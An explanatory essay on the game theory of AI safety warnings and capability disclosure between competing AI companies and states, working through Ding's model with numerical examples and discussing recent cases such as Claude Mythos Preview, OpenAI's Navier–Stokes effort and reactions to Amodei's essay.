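Advanced AI is more likely to have dangerous abilities, so a company that warns about one also gives its rivals a clue about its progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a company that has found verifiable evidence of a danger and can either publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets defenders reduce the danger, for example by repairing vulnerable software. It proves the danger is real but does not state how advanced the company is.

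A rival sees the warning and decides whether to accelerate its own research. Proof of the danger makes acceleration less attractive, but signs that the company is advanced make it more attractive, provided that the rival still has a chance to catch up. Ding's result depends on five quantities:

- q is the probability that a company with such evidence is advanced.
- u is how sure the rival must be that the company is advanced before acceleration pays.
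- b is the company's benefit from issuing a warning.
- K_H is what an advanced company loses if the rival accelerates.
- K_L is what a less advanced company loses, which is smaller because it has less of a lead to protect.

The company also pays a cost to verify and report the danger, which varies from case to case. If q is no higher than u, warnings never cause the rival to accelerate. If q is higher, the probability that a warning does so is

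b / [K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)]

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose q is 0.6, u is 0.4, the losses are 2 and 1, and the benefit of warning is 1.5. The denominator is 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8, so the rival accelerates after 1.5/2.8, or about 54%, of warnings. The next table shows why the rival accelerates after some warnings but not others.

| Warnings after which the rival accelerates | An advanced company warns if its cost is below | A less advanced company warns if its cost is below | Warnings that come from advanced companies | Rival's best response |
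|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% | Always accelerate |
| 54% | 0.43 | 0.96 | 40% | Either |
| All | It never warns | 0.5 | 0% | Never accelerate |

If the rival always accelerated, advanced companies would keep quiet, and warnings would no longer be a sign of progress. If it never accelerated, so many advanced companies would issue warnings that the rival would do better to accelerate. At 54%, the rival is exactly 40% sure that the company is advanced, so it has no reason to prefer accelerating over not accelerating, or the reverse.

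Now suppose a government rewards companies for warnings, which raises the benefit of issuing one from 1.5 to 2.1. The rival then accelerates after 75% of warnings. Both kinds of company also issue 40% more warnings, so the total number of accelerations almost doubles. Yet after each warning, the rival still believes there is a 40% chance that the company is advanced. A regulator that checked only whether the warnings were accurate and which companies issued them would see no sign of the faster race. If companies had to publish every danger they found, the rival would be 60% sure that the company was advanced and would always accelerate.

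### When warnings still reduce accidents

A warning can speed up the race and still make an accident less likely. In Ding's numerical example, defenders' response to a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and acceleration by the rival raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the risk on average as long as fewer than 75% of them cause acceleration. With the same figures in the case above, warnings reduce the risk when the benefit is 1.5 but leave it unchanged when the benefit is 2.1. The risk is lowest when the benefit is 1.05 and the rival accelerates after 37.5% of warnings.

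Ding also proves that a company's voluntary warnings lower the risk if its only reason to issue them is to avoid an accident that would harm it too. The company would not spend resources verifying a danger, and lose ground to a rival, if the warning would make an accident more likely. Publicity, legal protection and payments weaken this guarantee because they give the company other reasons to publish. A small reward can still be worthwhile if the company has little to lose from an accident and would otherwise say nothing.

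The guarantee also holds only if the company correctly predicts its rival's response. A company that misjudges how a competitor will interpret its warning could increase the danger while trying to reduce it.

A confidential channel to defenders can prevent much of the acceleration. Suppose a confidential report is worth 1.3 to the company and a public warning is worth 1.5 because it reaches more defenders. If public warnings caused acceleration more than 10% of the time, an advanced company would expect to lose more than the extra 0.2 and would report confidentially instead. The rival would then have no reason to respond to public warnings, since they wouldn't come from advanced companies. In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after 10% of public warnings, compared with 54% without the confidential channel.

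In Ding's example, a confidential channel cuts this figure from 60.6% to 8.3% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. The model assumes that rivals never learn of the confidential reports. In practice, a channel that reached many defenders would be more useful but also more likely to leak.

### Mythos and Navier–Stokes

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders repair the software. Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing", and a week after the announcement OpenAI expanded its own programme that gives cybersecurity defenders access to its models.

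As Ding points out, public records do not show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's programme had existed since February. Anthropic had also published test results for Mythos, so competitors did not have to infer its progress from the warning.

The evidence from China is no stronger. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private Chinese fears about a powerful American model that China cannot use, but those fears don't prove that development sped up. In June, Anthropic said it was getting closer to AI that improves itself, and asked for the option of a temporary global pause. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese efforts to develop the same technology. But the lead developer of Xiaomi's AI model had already predicted in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the next year,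 so Anthropic's warning cannot have given Chinese developers the idea.

The best-documented recent case of a rival responding to news of progress involved mathematics, not a safety warning. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics. They then had a new internal model work on all the open ones. Its AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

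OpenAI later learned that the rumour was about Levent Alpöge, who worked at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a related problem, not Navier–Stokes itself. OpenAI had therefore sped up partly because it overestimated what others had achieved, and an accurate announcement might have led it to speed up less.

But OpenAI says a sudden improvement in its own model also encouraged it to start. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster thinks OpenAI already had a team working on the problem and changed its focus after hearing about his work. The rumour may therefore have affected the timing and scale of OpenAI's effort more than the decision to make one. OpenAI also says it kept its usual safeguards, so the case is evidence that news of progress can speed up a competitor, but not that it makes the competitor less careful.

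### Revealing what AI is worth to you

Neither model covers the disclosure of values. Disclosing a high estimate of AI's benefits could persuade companies and governments outside the race to join. Suppose an outsider thinks it would have a 5% chance of winning and would have to spend $20 billion to compete. It should enter only if it values the prize at more than $400 billion. If its own estimate is $300 billion but the leading companies announce an estimate of $1 trillion, it might raise its estimate to $500 billion and enter.

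A new company entering the race would be harmful if it made everyone else hurry. Entry need not be harmful, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve matters in some circumstances. But companies attracted by a larger prize may be less cautious than a public project designed for safety.

The founding of OpenAI shows how a high estimate of AI's power can lead to a new competitor. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of the founders, who argued in 2015 that as many people as possible should have AI so that no small group would have "AI superpower". The quote is good evidence of Musk's stated motives, but it does not show that he formed his estimate because a rival disclosed its own.

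Disclosure could also confirm an existing rival's fears. Whether this makes the race worse depends on how much the two sides trusted each other before. In the earlier example of two states, a "cautious" state that values AI at 2 holds back if it is more than 30% sure that its rival will too, while an "eager" state that values AI at 5 always races. Suppose a cautious state and an eager state honestly reveal their values to each other.

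| Share of states that are cautious | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Every state races | Two cautious states can hold back (4% of pairs) |
| 50% | Every cautious state can hold back | Cautious states hold back only against each other (25% of pairs) |

When only 20% of states are cautious, disclosing states' values makes some restraint possible and removes none. When 50% are cautious, two cautious states could have held back without disclosure. But half of all pairs contain one cautious and one eager state, and in those pairs the cautious state starts to race when it learns that its rival is eager. It is right to protect itself, but an accident becomes more likely for everyone. Disclosure is therefore most useful when distrust would otherwise prevent any restraint. If there is already enough trust for cautious states to hold back, disclosure can only reduce restraint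 in this example.

Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown is a clear recent case of a leader revealing values that alarmed a rival. He warned that the whole world would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also called for continued restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook".

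The day after the essay appeared, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI available to everyone. He especially did not want Anthropic to control it, and said this was why he had chosen DeepSeek and stayed there. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, reports that the post went viral and drew overwhelmingly supportive comments. Zhang thinks Chinese technologists used to believe their American counterparts had similar hopes for AI, and are now furious to discover that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

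Liu's case is direct evidence that a rival's stated aims can make people more determined to compete, but it involves only one researcher and his online supporters. Liu had joined DeepSeek before the essay, and he also said he had to race because other companies would continue without him. DeepSeek made no comment supporting him. It is also hard to separate the effect of Amodei's values from the effect of the chip restrictions he wanted, which would hurt Chinese developers whatever his motives.

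Zhang also describes political analysts in Beijing who look for a coordinated plot against China and miss how sincere some American beliefs are. A franker exchange might correct that mistake without reassuring them. If an American executive sincerely believes that democracies must dominate AI, a Chinese official has reason to worry even without a plot.

### What to reveal, to whom and when

Details of a danger should go first to the people who can fix it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends this for specific vulnerabilities, and suggests that companies could give commercially sensitive information to the government instead of the public. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported a similar tiered system, in which the public would get general findings and trusted technical bodies would get detailed scenarios.

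Some participants also wanted legal protection for companies that report dangers. Ding's model suggests that confidential reports should get the same protection as public ones. In the case above, if protection adds 0.6 to the value of both kinds of report, a public warning is still worth only 0.2 more than a confidential one, and the rival still accelerates after only 10% of public warnings. If protection covered only public warnings, the difference would grow to 0.8, and the rival would accelerate after 40% of them.

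Whether to disclose capability is a harder question, because secrecy and openness can each make a race more dangerous. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that disclosing how a company uses its own models could expose its working methods to competitors. But hidden progress makes a shared slowdown harder to sustain, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that companies can therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they release a model, for example through evaluators who work inside the company.

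If an evaluator revealed capabilities only when rivals were far apart, the rivals would soon learn to treat silence as evidence that they were close. They would do better to agree on a disclosure rule before anyone knows who is ahead, and then follow it whatever the evaluator finds.

The effect of disclosure depends on timing because races can become more decisive as the technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and the United States greatly increased its spending. In the model, openness about capability is safest in the early, uncertain period. AI companies that wait until success looks close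 may therefore choose the worst time to reveal how evenly matched they are.

A government can reveal which agreements it would accept without announcing how much it thinks winning is worth. An offer to stop if its rival does too, with inspections, would show the rival that the government is not in deadlock. The offer would also give outsiders less reason to join the race than announcing an estimate that winning is worth $1 trillion.

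Rivals could make such offers together through a mediator. Each would tell the mediator privately whether it would accept joint restraint under inspection, and the mediator would announce the answers only if both said yes. A side that said no would not learn whether the other had been willing, so a government could answer without first telling an eager rival that it was willing to stop. But if there was no announcement, a cautious government that had said yes would know its rival had refused, so this method could not preserve restraint that depended on misplaced trust.
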